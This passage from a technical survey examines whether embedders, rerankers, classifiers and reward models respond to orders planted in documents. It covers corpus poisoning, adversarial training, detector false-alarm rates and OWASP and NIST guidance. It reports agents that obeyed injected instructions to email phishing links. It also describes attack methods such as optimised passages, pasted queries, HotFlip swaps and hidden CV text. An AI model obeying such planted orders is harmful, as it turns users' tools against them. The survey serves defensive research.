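A typical BERT classifier or cross-encoder drops that layer and adds a new one, $s=\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{z}+b$. If a planted instruction changes $\mathbf{z}$ by a vector $\boldsymbol\delta$, the score changes by $\mathbf{w}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$. The examples used to train $\mathbf{w}$ contain no instructions about scores, so training does not push this product to be positive for "rank this first" and negative for "rank this last". If $\mathbf{w}$ and $\boldsymbol\delta$ pointed in unrelated directions in 768 dimensions, their cosine similarity would typically be about $1/\sqrt{768}\approx0.04$, with either sign. An instruction can still change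 the score, as almost any added text can, but it would move the score in the requested direction only by chance.

An embedder is also limited because it computes a document's vector before any query arrives. If an instruction in the document shifts that vector by $\boldsymbol\delta$, the score for a query $\mathbf{q}$ changes by $\mathbf{q}\cdot\boldsymbol\delta$ when the model uses dot products. To raise the page's score for every query, the instruction would have to push the vector towards the average query, which is where GASLITE's optimised passages end up. An instruction to match one kind of query, such as those about headphones, has to name the topic. Naming it would by itself bring the page closer to those queries, so an embedder that followed the instruction would look much like one that didn't.

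In one experiment, Hewitt and colleagues used pretrained models as scorers. They gave each model an instruction and checked whether it assigned a higher probability to the matching answer than to the answer for some other instruction. Llama 2 did so 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after, and OLMo did so 74.5% of the time before and 74.3% after. So the pretrained models scored answers as well as the tuned ones on this test. But the wrong answers were about unrelated subjects, so a method that only counts shared words might do well too. For example, an answer to "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" probably contains the word "tiramisu", while an answer to a random other request probably doesn't. A stricter test would include answers that are on the right subject but don't do what the instruction asks.

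### Filling in blanks

BERT and its relatives don't write from left to right, but they can fill in a blank. Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, used this to classify text with RoBERTa, a version of BERT with better pretraining. To rate a restaurant review, they added a sentence such as "All in all, it was ___" and compared how well "terrible", "bad", "okay", "good" and "great" fitted the gap. If $P(x)$ is the text with the added sentence, $v(l)$ the word that stands for label $l$, and $M$ the model's score for a word in the gap, the probability of a label is

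$$q(l\mid x)=\frac{e^{M(v(l)\mid P(x))}}{\sum_{l'}e^{M(v(l')\mid P(x))}}$$

MonoT5 uses the same formula with two labels. The next table compares this method with an ordinary classifier, which adds a new last layer to the same RoBERTa model. The figures are percentages of correct labels. For the sentence pairs, the label is whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither.

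| Task | Guessing | Blank, no training (average and best wording) | New layer, 10 examples | Blank, 10 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant ratings | 20 | 33.8 and 40.8 | 21.1 | 52.9 |
| News categories | 25 | 69.5 and 79.4 | 25.0 | 87.5 |
| Question topics | 10 | 44.0 and 56.4 | 10.1 | 63.8 |
| Sentence pairs | 33 | 39.1 and 43.8 | 34.2 | 41.8 |

With ten examples, the new layer did no better than guessing, while filling in the blank worked well on three of the four tasks. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Schick and Schütze also let the fill-in-the-blank method learn from unlabelled texts. But even without any training, that method beat the new layer on every task. What RoBERTa learned in pretraining is much easier to reach through the layer that predicts words than through a new one. For the same reason, an order planted in a document would presumably be unlikely to affect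 a score produced by a new layer.

But "All in all, it was ___" is the start of a sentence that a reviewer might write, not an instruction, and RoBERTa completes it. The engineer also wrote it, whereas an attacker would have to put their text inside the review.

Masked models can also pick up a task from examples. In *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners*, Samuel (2024) generated text with DeBERTa, a BERT-type model with 1.5 billion parameters, by adding blanks to the end of a prompt and having the model fill them one after another. He did not change its weights. With one worked example in the prompt, DeBERTa averaged 68.4 on a set of language-understanding tasks, close to the 68.9 of GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. DeBERTa was much worse than GPT-3 at answering factual questions from memory. The language-understanding result removes one possible objection to the pretraining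 hypothesis, that only models trained to predict the next word could pick up a task from a prompt.

Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025) note in *It's All in The [MASK]* that the ability to learn from examples in a prompt appears only in masked models with at least 900 million parameters. Most encoders in search engines and filters are much smaller. The original BERT-base has about 110 million.

Clavié and colleagues also gave three encoders of roughly 400 million parameters the same instruction tuning, with 20 million examples from the FLAN collection. On a multiple-choice exam where guessing would give 25%, ModernBERT, a 2024 model, scored 43.1%. A GTE encoder with an equally modern design but less varied pretraining text scored 36.7%, and RoBERTa scored 33.1%. Clavié and colleagues think varied pretraining text matters most. Their comparison covers only tuned models, so it doesn't measure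 what pretraining achieves by itself, and the exam tests knowledge as well as the ability to follow a request. But if pretraining alone had prepared RoBERTa to follow instructions, tuning on 20 million examples should have raised it more than eight points above guessing.

### An apple labelled "iPod"

CLIP, an image model that OpenAI released in 2021, shows how text can control a score without containing an instruction. OpenAI trained it contrastively on pictures and their captions, so it places a picture's vector near the vector of a fitting description. To classify a picture, it compares the picture's vector with those of several labels and picks the closest.

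Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) found in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* that writing in a picture can outweigh what the picture shows. The Decoder reported that CLIP classified an apple as an iPod when they stuck a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it. According to OpenAI, writing dollar signs across a photo of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank. One unit in the network responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", so the dollar signs activate it as a picture of a piggy bank would.

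*Dyslexify*, a 2025 paper on a defence, blames CLIP's reliance on text during training. Captions often repeat the text on a sign or package in the picture, so a model can do well in training by matching that text to the caption. The problem extends beyond the original CLIP. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a benchmark in which misleading labels lowered the accuracy of 99 vision-language models by 26% on average. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) still describes CLIP as paying too much attention to written text.

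CLIP was not instruction-tuned, yet a note with only the word "iPod" on it is enough to make CLIP label an apple as an iPod. If a note reading "Classify this as an iPod" produced the same label, that would therefore not show that CLIP was following an instruction. Experiments on text embedders also need a control text that contains the key words without the instruction, because an instruction nearly always includes the words for the result it is meant to produce.

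### Embedders that do take instructions

Embedders with extra training in following instructions have been surprisingly weak at it in tests. If pretraining made embedders responsive to instructions, these should be very good at it. *FollowIR* had already found in 2024 that retrieval models used instructions mostly as a source of keywords.

Instruction training usually adds instructions only to queries. *Compass-Embedding v4* (2026) describes the common setup, in which an instruction such as "retrieve relevant passages that answer the query" precedes the question and the documents are left unchanged. Engineers can therefore compute document vectors once and reuse them for many tasks. As a result, the model is trained on thousands of instructions in queries but is not trained to act on one inside a document.

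Even the instructions in queries often have little effect. In *Your Prompt Should Do More*, Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues (2026) tried about 50 instructions, including irrelevant ones and one made of random keystrokes, on eight recent embedders. The two tasks were finding the answer to a science question and finding the translation of an English sentence. Irrelevant instructions regularly scored as well as relevant ones, and for one eight-billion-parameter model, the random keystrokes were among the best instructions for science questions.

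A harder version of the tests added a paraphrase of each query to the collection. For "Why is the sky blue?" this might be "What makes the sky look blue?" A model that only compares meanings will rank the paraphrase first, even when the instruction asks for an answer. On the science questions, none of the eight embedders ranked the right answer first more than 6.2% of the time, even with the instruction that suited it best. Results were better on translation, where two of the models stayed above 95% with their best instruction and language.

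Myntti and colleagues suspected that the training data was the cause. In contrastive training, the wrong texts are nearly always other documents, so a model never learns that a rewording of the query can be wrong. They trained the smallest Qwen3 embedder further on data where the wrong texts sometimes included a paraphrase of the query. The table shows the percentage of examples in two held-out sets where the right text ranked first.

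| Task | Before, ordinary test | Before, with paraphrases | After, ordinary test | After, with paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the passage that answers a question | 72.4 | 1.4 | 70.6 | 47.0 |
| Find the translation of a sentence | 84.4 | 10.2 | 83.7 | 56.9 |

The embedder's original training with instructions had left it at 1.4%. In the ordinary test this failure was invisible, because the collection contained nothing that would tempt the model to ignore the instruction. Further training on the same data without the paraphrases didn't help. (The failure is also narrower than 1.4% sounds, since the right passage was still in the top five 77.8% of the time.)

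Embedders whose output changes with an instruction are much easier to find than embedders that follow it. In *One prompt is not enough*, Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026) gave six embedders about 40 sensible wordings of the instruction for each of 11 tasks. Scores typically varied by 2–6% of their average, but by 30–45% for some pairings of a BGE model and a task. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen could rank any of the six models first by choosing the best wordings for that model and the worst for the others. All the wordings for a task meant the same thing, so a model that followed them should have scored about the same each time.

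### Tracing the ability to instruction tuning

The closest comparison of pretrained and tuned versions comes from Luo and Chatziafratis (2026), in *Lend Me Your Eyes*. They gave LLMs a text followed by one of two questions about it, for instance what a customer feels and what the customer needs. At the point where the model is about to answer, they measured how much attention it pays to each word of the text. If $w_j(q)$ is the share that goes to word $j$ under question $q$, the difference between two questions is

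$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_j\left|w_j(q_1)-w_j(q_2)\right|$$

A value of 0 means the model uses the same words for both questions, and 1 means it uses entirely different words for each.

In the instruction-tuned models, this value stayed near zero through the first half of the network and then rose. In the versions with only pretraining, it was much lower at every layer. Luo and Chatziafratis conclude that instruction tuning largely creates this way of reading. But Llama's pretrained version did shift its attention when they asked about the topic or location of news articles, so some of it came from pretraining in that case.

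They then passed the attention weights to embedders that had no training with instructions and normally ignore the question, even when it is part of the input. On a test where 100 means ignoring the question and 200 means always following it, attention weights from a tuned Qwen3 model raised BGE-large from 100 to 157.8 without further training. Weights from the pretrained versions helped much less, except those from Llama on the news articles.

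In the same experiment, a simple classifier could predict a news article's country from its ordinary embedding with 94–96% accuracy, even though the embeddings didn't group articles by country. Similarly, an embedding could encode that a document contains an order without the order having its intended effect on any ranking.

Luo and Chatziafratis gave the pretrained versions their input in the chat format of the tuned ones, which may have put the pretrained versions at a disadvantage in the comparison. But Wen and colleagues also used identical formatting, and their pretrained model complied with most orders. The two studies measured different things, and it is hard to say whether a pretrained decoder can respond to instructions because the answer depends on which output the researcher looks at.

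### The experiment that would decide

All this evidence is indirect, because it covers models that write, instructions in queries, and blanks that an engineer has set up. A direct test would plant orders inside documents and compare embedders built on pretrained decoders with embedders built on instruction-tuned ones. A limited search found no such test. Sung and colleagues planted orders in documents for an embedder, and the shopping study measured how often an override order made a listing lose its place in the search results, but neither compared the two kinds of model or reversed the planted order.

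The experiment wouldn't be expensive, since models with a few hundred million to a few billion parameters would do. It could run like this:

1. Choose a decoder whose pretraining text is open to inspection, such as OLMo. Keep one copy as it is, tune one on instructions with answers, and tune one on the answers alone, as Hewitt and colleagues did. Choose an encoder as well, such as ModernBERT, with and without instruction tuning.
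2. Turn every copy into an embedder and into two rerankers, one with a new last layer and one that compares the logits for "yes" and "no". Use the same search data each time, and remove anything from it that looks like an instruction.
3. Take passages from the middle of each ranking, so that they can move up or down.
4. Add an order, the opposite order, the same words in random order, or a neutral sentence of equal length, and record the scores.

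"Put the other pages below this one" and "Put this one below the other pages" have opposite meanings but use exactly the same words, so BM25 scores them identically. Neither order contains "not". The experimenter can again split the effect into a part $c$ that both orders share and a part $r$ that reverses with the meaning and is positive if the model obeys. This time, $c$ is measured against the score with the neutral sentence. The scrambled versions show how far word order alone moves a score. If two random scramblings often differ by as much as the two orders do, $r$ is noise.

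The experiment needs many wordings, not just a single pair of sentences, because two wordings of the same order had opposite effects on the BERT router. Each wording should count as one observation, however many passages it is added to. With 20 wordings, 15 or more would move scores in the right direction by chance about 2% of the time.

The experimenter also has to check that a low $r$ isn't due to the model failing to tell the two sentences apart. Wu and Zhang found that retrievers almost never handled a reversed relation correctly, and "this one below the other pages" is such a relation. Orders with "first" and "last" would be easier. Including an LLM reranker known to follow planted orders would also help, because if even that model shows no reversal, the problem is in the sentences.

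These are the main possible results:

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| $r$ is near zero in all the new scoring models, but not in the LLM reranker | Training for search doesn't carry an order through to the score, whatever the model learned before |
| $r$ is clearly positive only in copies tuned on instructions with answers | Instruction tuning is the source, and its effect survives training for search |
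| $r$ is also positive in the copy tuned on answers alone, but not in the untouched one | Pretraining supplies the association, but later training has to bring it out |
| $r$ is positive in the untouched copies too | Pretraining alone is enough |
| $r$ is positive only in rerankers that compare "yes" and "no" | The association is in the weights, but a new layer or a vector doesn't use it |
| $r$ is positive in decoders and near zero in encoders | The design of the model or its pretraining task matters |
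| $c$ is large and $r$ is near zero | The models respond to the words of the order as cues |
| $r$ is clearly negative | The models can tell the orders apart but don't obey them |

Several of these could occur together. The experimenter should also measure $r$ at intervals during the training for search. If $r$ starts positive and then shrinks, pretraining created the response and the later training removed it.

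On current evidence, pretraining alone probably doesn't make embedders, or classifiers with a new last layer, respond to instructions. Nothing in their training connects an instruction to the score, and even embedders trained on thousands of instructions in queries often fail to follow them. The most likely exception is a reranker that compares "yes" and "no" on top of a pretrained decoder, because such decoders follow instructions when generating text and the reranker uses the same layer to produce its score.

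## Securing a pipeline made of several models

Hostile text can be a threat even if embedders and most classifiers don't follow instructions. Ben-Tov and Sharif took over embedders' rankings with text that contained no instructions. An embedder can also pass an instruction on to an LLM that follows it, as happened in Chang and colleagues' tests.

A high rank also doesn't mean that a text can be trusted. A relevance score measures how well a text fits a query, and a page full of lies can fit very well. Tamber and colleagues give the example of a passage about heart disease that began with a command to print a threat against all humans. GPT-5.1 gave it the top grade for relevance, which was reasonable because the passage did answer the question. But an engineer who took the grade as approval would pass the command on to the next model.

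### What each stage passes on

Scoring models output numbers, but the pipeline uses those numbers to choose documents and then sends the documents on in full. Text that had no effect at one stage is still there at the next. In the shop's pipeline, the failures look like this:

| Stage | What can get past it | What this does further on |
|---|---|---|
| Embedder | Optimised gibberish, copied questions | The reranker receives the whole page, including any order in it |
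| Reranker | False claims on the right subject, and orders if the reranker is an LLM | The hostile page moves up and a genuine one drops out |
| Classifier | Anything outside its categories, such as a false returns policy | The page counts as "safe", though the label covers only spam and abuse |
| LLM | False claims and orders | The customer gets a wrong answer, or a connected tool gets a harmful request |

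Hostile documents also take up places in the embedder's results. Suppose the embedder returns ten documents and six are hostile. If the reranker has to choose five, even a perfect reranker passes on at least one hostile document, because only four are genuine.

### One definition of failure for three kinds of model

Scoring models have enough in common that the same training might protect several of them. Tamber and colleagues tried this on an embedder (the unsupervised E5), a reranker built on Qwen3-0.6B, and a reward model built on the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. A reward model scores an LLM's answers during training so that the LLM learns to write high-scoring ones. All three models fail when they score a worse text above a better one. This definition of failure doesn't require the researchers to decide which texts are harmful, a hard question in tests of models that write freely.

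They used five attacks. Three of them edit an irrelevant passage, or an answer that people had rejected, until it wins:

- Character edits insert, delete or swap letters, and repeat, remove or move words.
- Gradient-guided swaps are HotFlip again, and need the weights.
- Plausible-word swaps use words that a masked language model proposes because they fit the context.

The program tries 256 variants at each step and keeps the best 16, for up to 512 steps. The other two attacks, stray sentences and pasted queries, come from Tamber and Lin's earlier work.

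The main defence is a penalty during training. For each passage $d$, the program makes an altered copy $\tilde d$, with a swapped token or an added sentence for example, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}+w\cdot\max\big(0,\ s(q,\tilde d)-s(q,d)\big)^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}$ is the usual contrastive loss and $w$ sets the strength. A copy that scores the same as its original or lower costs nothing. If it scores higher, doubling the gap makes the penalty four times as large.

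The rule for pasted queries is looser because it allows the query to raise an irrelevant passage's score somewhat. The program pastes the query into an irrelevant passage and applies the penalty only if that passage then outscores the relevant one.

Training on embedding noise works differently, because it changes no words. The program shifts the tokens' vectors $\mathbf{e}$ by a small amount $\boldsymbol\delta$, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the model on both versions:

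$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\mathbf{e})+\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}}(\mathbf{e}+\boldsymbol\delta),\qquad |\boldsymbol\delta|\le\epsilon$$

The researchers also trained models to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores. This helped little, so they left it out when they combined the methods.

### What the training achieved

The table shows attack success rates, in percent, for models without adversarial training and models trained on character edits, gradient-guided swaps, embedding noise and injected content together. For the three editing attacks, the figure in brackets is the average number of steps, counting a failed attack as 512 steps.

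| Model | Character edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Plausible-word swaps | Stray sentence | Pasted query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder, ordinary | 99.7 (63) | 100 (16) | 100 (34) | 31.2 | 4.3 |
| Embedder, combined training | 93.5 (163) | 100 (24) | 100 (44) | 10.4 | 1.3 |
| Reranker, ordinary | 94.2 (122) | 97.9 (62) | 93.8 (88) | 21.1 | 3.1 |
| Reranker, combined training | 80.8 (273) | 94.5 (151) | 92.4 (116) | 0.3 | 0.03 |
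| Reward model, ordinary | 93.3 (98) | 95.3 (94) | 99.3 (49) | 2.3 | – |
| Reward model, combined training | 62.7 (276) | 64.7 (272) | 97.0 (83) | 0.03 | – |

The training nearly eliminated the reranker's problem with injected content and reduced the embedder's by about two-thirds. It helped much less against an attacker who can keep editing the text. An attacker with the embedder's weights still succeeded every time using gradient-guided swaps, and needed only eight more steps on average.

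Training against one kind of attack often did little against the others. When the researchers trained the reranker only on injected content, the success rate of stray sentences fell to 0.2%, but gradient-guided swaps became slightly easier, taking 52 steps instead of 62. Training on character edits raised the number of swap steps to 106, but stray sentences succeeded slightly more often than before training, at 23.0%. For the reward model, however, training on injected content also made edits and swaps harder.

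Training with embedding noise seemed to help the embedder resist stray sentences, but the effect was small. Even the strongest setting lowered the attack's success rate only from 31.2% to 27.0%. Tamber and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.58 between the strength of this training and the attack's success, which measures how consistent the effect is rather than its size.

None of this made search worse, and with combined training, average nDCG@10 (on a scale of 0 to 100) rose from 57.0 to 57.7 for the embedder and from 61.5 to 62.4 for the reranker. The training takes a moderate amount of computing time, about 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor for the embedder and 40 hours on four for the reranker. A company that already trains its own embedder or reranker has little reason not to train it this way.

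The injected sentences in the tests were new to the models but came from the same two sources as the training sentences, MS MARCO and Wikipedia. The tests also didn't measure the effect of injected instructions separately, so it is unknown whether this training would help an LLM reranker resist them.

Training an LLM with a reward model can have the same effect as attacking the reward model, because training reinforces whatever text scores highly, whether or not it is good. This is called reward hacking. Tamber and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with an ordinary reward model and with a strongly trained robust one, then had Gemini 3 Flash compare the answers. The Llama model trained with the robust reward model won 46.5% of comparisons and lost 42.5% in one setting, and won 45.8% and lost 38.9% in the other. These gains are small, and the judge is itself an LLM that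 attackers can fool, though nobody was attacking it here.

Using a bigger model is no substitute for this training. Among three Skywork reward models, the three-billion-parameter model resisted edits and swaps better than the one- and eight-billion-parameter models, and stray sentences were most effective against the eight-billion-parameter model.

### Why a short test makes a model look safe

The high success rates in the table partly reflect how long the program kept trying. Tamber and colleagues attacked an ordinary embedder and one with strong training on character edits, once with a small search and once with a large one:

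| Embedder | Small search (up to 8,192 variants) | Large search (up to 131,072 variants) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.2% | 99.7% |
| Trained on character edits | 9.3% | 78.0% |

Training appeared to prevent 87% of otherwise successful attacks in the small search, but only 22% in the large one. In the large search, attacks took 63 steps on average before training and 263 after. The small search stopped at 128 steps, too early for most attacks on the trained model to succeed, so attacks that training had only slowed looked as if they had been prevented.

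Slowing an attack is still useful if the attacker has to send every variant to the shop's own system, where an engineer can limit requests and hide the scores. It is much less useful if the attacker can download the same model and run the search on their own hardware.

### Why most alarms are false

Many of the defences so far are detectors that flag hostile documents. How useful an alarm is depends heavily on how rare hostile documents are. Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that are hostile, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches, and $f$ the share of clean documents that it flags. The share of alarms that are false is

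$$P(\text{clean}\mid\text{alarm})=\frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f+\pi t}$$

Take a detector that catches 97% of hostile documents and flags 2.7% of clean ones, and run it on a million documents:

| Hostile documents | Caught | Clean documents flagged | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 97,000 | 24,300 | 20% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,700 | 26,730 | 73% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 970 | 26,973 | 96.5% |
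| 1 in 10,000 | 97 | 26,997 | 99.6% |

The detector is equally accurate in every row. Researchers often test on sets where a tenth or even half of the documents are hostile, which makes the share of real alarms much higher than a shop would see. If one document in 10,000 is hostile, the detector would have to flag fewer than one clean document in 10,000 for even half of its alarms to be real.

Hostile documents can be rare even among the top ten results, where planted documents aim to rank. If one search in a thousand is under attack, and one in ten of its results is hostile, the average over all searches is again one hostile result in 10,000.

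Published detectors are far less accurate than this would require. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (2026) describes a detector that catches over 90% of attacks, with a false-alarm rate just above 10%, in its balanced setting on the LLM Phi-4-mini. If one case in 10,000 is an attack, it raises more than a thousand false alarms for each real attack. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) tests a method that compares how a document fares across different types of query. With the threshold set at one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, the method produced fewer than ten alerts a day, few enough for people to review, but a threshold that strict usually lets more hostile documents through.

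A detector's alarm rate can also vary between collections. In the same experiments, a detector based on unusual keywords performed very differently on a security forum than on a general collection, because words that suggest an attack are normal on the forum.

The shop's response to an alarm matters as much as the detector's error rate. The shop needs a reliable alarm before it deletes a customer's post or bans a supplier. A false alarm does little harm if the shop only leaves the document out of the LLM's prompt and uses the next result instead. With five clean documents per search, the example detector would wrongly remove at least one document in 13% of searches ($1-0.973^5$), and most customers wouldn't notice.

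Some detectors also fail when the attacker plants more documents. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested six detectors on a question-answering system. The best two separated attacked searches from clean ones almost perfectly with one planted document, but did slightly worse than guessing with five. Even at a nominal false-alarm rate of 20%, no detector caught more than 4 of 96 successful attacks. The two best detectors measure contrasts, so they probably fail when hostile documents fill the results and nothing stands out.

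People aren't much better at spotting fluent adversarial text. In *SilentRetrieval*, ten people with language research experience reviewed 600 documents. They flagged 14.7% of the documents planted by the paper's new attack, compared with 56.7% of those planted by an older attack, PoisonedRAG.

Engineers should also check which attacks a defence does not cover. *RAGuard* (2026) offers several layers of protection against false facts in a collection, but excludes from its scope written instructions, hidden triggers, white-box attacks and floods of irrelevant passages.

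### Which design measures have evidence behind them

An engineer can also change the pipeline so that an attack has to fool more than one model, or does less damage when it succeeds. Some of these measures have been tested, while others are supported mainly by argument.

**Combining word-based and embedding search** has partial support, since the passages that Zhong and colleagues optimised against Contriever failed under BM25. A common way to merge two result lists gives each document the score

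$$\sum_{\text{lists}}\frac{1}{60+\text{rank}}$$

A gibberish passage that ranks first in the embedding search and doesn't appear in the word search scores $1/61\approx0.016$. A help page in 20th place in both lists scores $2/80=0.025$ and ranks above it, as does any page above 62nd place in both. But if the engineer instead takes the top five from each list, the gibberish still gets through.

Combined search gives little protection against documents that copy words from the query, because those words raise a document's rank in both lists. Sung and colleagues got documents past a similar combination by including only a few words from the query. An attacker who expects a combined search can also add likely keywords to an optimised passage.

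**Using models from different families** has better support, but only for some attacks. If a tenth of hostile pages get past each of two stages and the failures are unrelated, one in a hundred gets past both, but if both stages respond to the same cue, the second adds almost nothing. Passages optimized with HotFlip to fool one embedder almost never fooled another, so a second model should stop most of them. Passages with the query pasted in often fooled both an embedder and a reranker. The rerankers that Yang and colleagues added stopped nearly all plain instructions, but most false passages written to suit rerankers still worked.

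The case for **limiting who can write to the collection** rests mostly on argument, but the argument is strong because corpus poisoning requires adding text. A shop can't close its reviews and forum, but it can answer questions about returns using only pages that staff wrote. Capping documents per account might also help, because an attacker usually needs many passages to cover many different questions, though they can get around the cap by opening more accounts.

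Any limit on what a user may read has to apply before the ranking. Eric (2026), a developer writing on a Taiwanese technology site, explains in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題* ("Security Issues of Vector Databases and Embeddings") that similarity can be used to find the passage that best matches a query, but not to determine whether the user may read it. Eric recommends removing everything the user may not read and then ranking the rest, and warns against using a similarity score as a trust score.

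**Recording provenance**, meaning who wrote each document and how it entered the collection, lets the shop find everything else from the same source after discovering one hostile page, though it doesn't stop an attack. The record has to cover copies and vectors as well as originals. In an earlier experiment, Eric withdrew a poisoned document but didn't rebuild the search collection, and the model kept receiving the old text.

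**Restricting what the generator may do** needs the least testing, because some restrictions make a harmful action impossible. An LLM with no way to send email can't email a phishing link, whatever instructions a document contains. Chang and colleagues' GPT-4o agents could send email, and they usually sent the phishing link.

This measure doesn't protect a pipeline when the answer itself causes the harm. Yin and colleagues' shopping assistant only recommended products, and attackers could still get it to recommend their own. The shop could have its LLM name the source of each claim so that customers can tell store policy from a forum post, but this helps only if they look at the source.

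### What OWASP and NIST recommend

In August 2026, OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, issued a new Top 10 for applications built on LLMs. The list ranks prompt injection first, data and model poisoning fifth, and weaknesses in vectors and embeddings ninth. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, a summary by the security training company HackerDNA, the entry on embeddings covers attacks that exploit the geometry of the vector space, many of which work even when the retrieved text contains nothing malicious. This is consistent with the results of GASLITE and similar attacks.

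OWASP's ranks are a poor guide to how common these attacks are. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) reports that a community vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and data on real incidents for one-quarter. Prompt injection would not have made the list on incident data alone. OWASP argues that good defences keep incidents out of the record. That may be true, but the data would also fit a smaller risk than experts believe.

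OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*, from the previous edition, recommends access controls inside the vector database, accepting data only from verified sources, labelling documents when combining collections, and keeping logs that nobody can alter. One of its examples is a CV with white text on a white background that tells an LLM to recommend the candidate. To prevent this, OWASP proposes software that ignores formatting and detects hidden text. That would also expose the hidden paragraphs in spam, but it wouldn't affect a page whose hostile text is visible. OWASP doesn't report tests of any of these measures.

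The 2026 edition puts more weight on limiting damage. Invicti quotes its advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. HackerDNA reports that the edition also uses the programmer Simon Willison's check, which considers an agent dangerous if it can access private data, takes in text from strangers and can send information out. The agents in Chang and colleagues' email tests met all three conditions, and removing any one condition would have prevented the worst attacks.

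NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) is more a classification of attacks than a manual. It covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models, and prompt injection and other attacks on generative ones. A retrieval pipeline contains both kinds of model, so its engineers need both parts of the classification. The OECD notes that the document pairs each class of attack with countermeasures and describes their limits. GovCIO Media & Research's *AI Risk Framework Can Help Mitigate Machine-Learning Threats* quotes a NIST warning that an attacker can poison a model by controlling "a few dozen training samples". Wallace, Zhao and colleagues' attack, which used 50 concealed examples, shows that this is realistic.

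NIST's scheme for predictive models uses "poisoning" only for attacks on training, while OWASP also uses it for hostile documents in a search collection. The remedy depends on which meaning is intended. HackerDNA says that nobody can patch poisoning and that the owner has to recheck the data, retrain or replace the model, which is right for poisoned weights but not for a poisoned collection.

### Attacks and defences by component

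The last column gives the defence with the best test results so far, which in several rows is still a weak one.

| Component | Demonstrated attack | Access the attacker needs | Best-tested defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder using dot products | Optimised passages with long vectors | The weights, and permission to add documents | Shortening or removing long vectors, which removed most of the danger |
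| Embedder using cosine similarity | Optimised passages | The weights or the vectors the service returns, and permission to add documents | Perplexity filter, which attackers can plan for |
| Embedder or cross-encoder | Pasted queries and stray sentences | Permission to add documents | Training on injected content, as Tamber and colleagues did |
| MonoT5 | Words from the prompt, such as "relevant:" | A guess at the prompt, and permission to add documents | No tested defence, but ColBERT was much less sensitive |
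| LLM reranker or judge | Written orders | Permission to add documents | A filter or guard that looks for orders, which misses ordinary sales text |
| Spam filter | Innocent words | An email account for testing | Retraining on examples of the attack |
| Toxicity classifier | Misspellings, missing spaces, friendly words | Permission to post | Training on padded comments, which covers only the friendly words |
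| Router | Optimised prefix | The scores of a similar open router | A detector trained on the attack |
| Reward model | Character edits and word swaps | The scores, plus the weights for gradient-guided swaps | Combined training, which mostly makes attacks slower |
| Any model with poisoned training | Hidden trigger | Some of the training data, or weights that the victim downloads | Merging with another model's weights, so far only for LLM judges |
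| LLM at the end of the pipeline | Optimised prefix followed by an order | The embedder's vectors, and permission to add documents | A cross-encoder reranker, tested only on orders without the optimised prefix |
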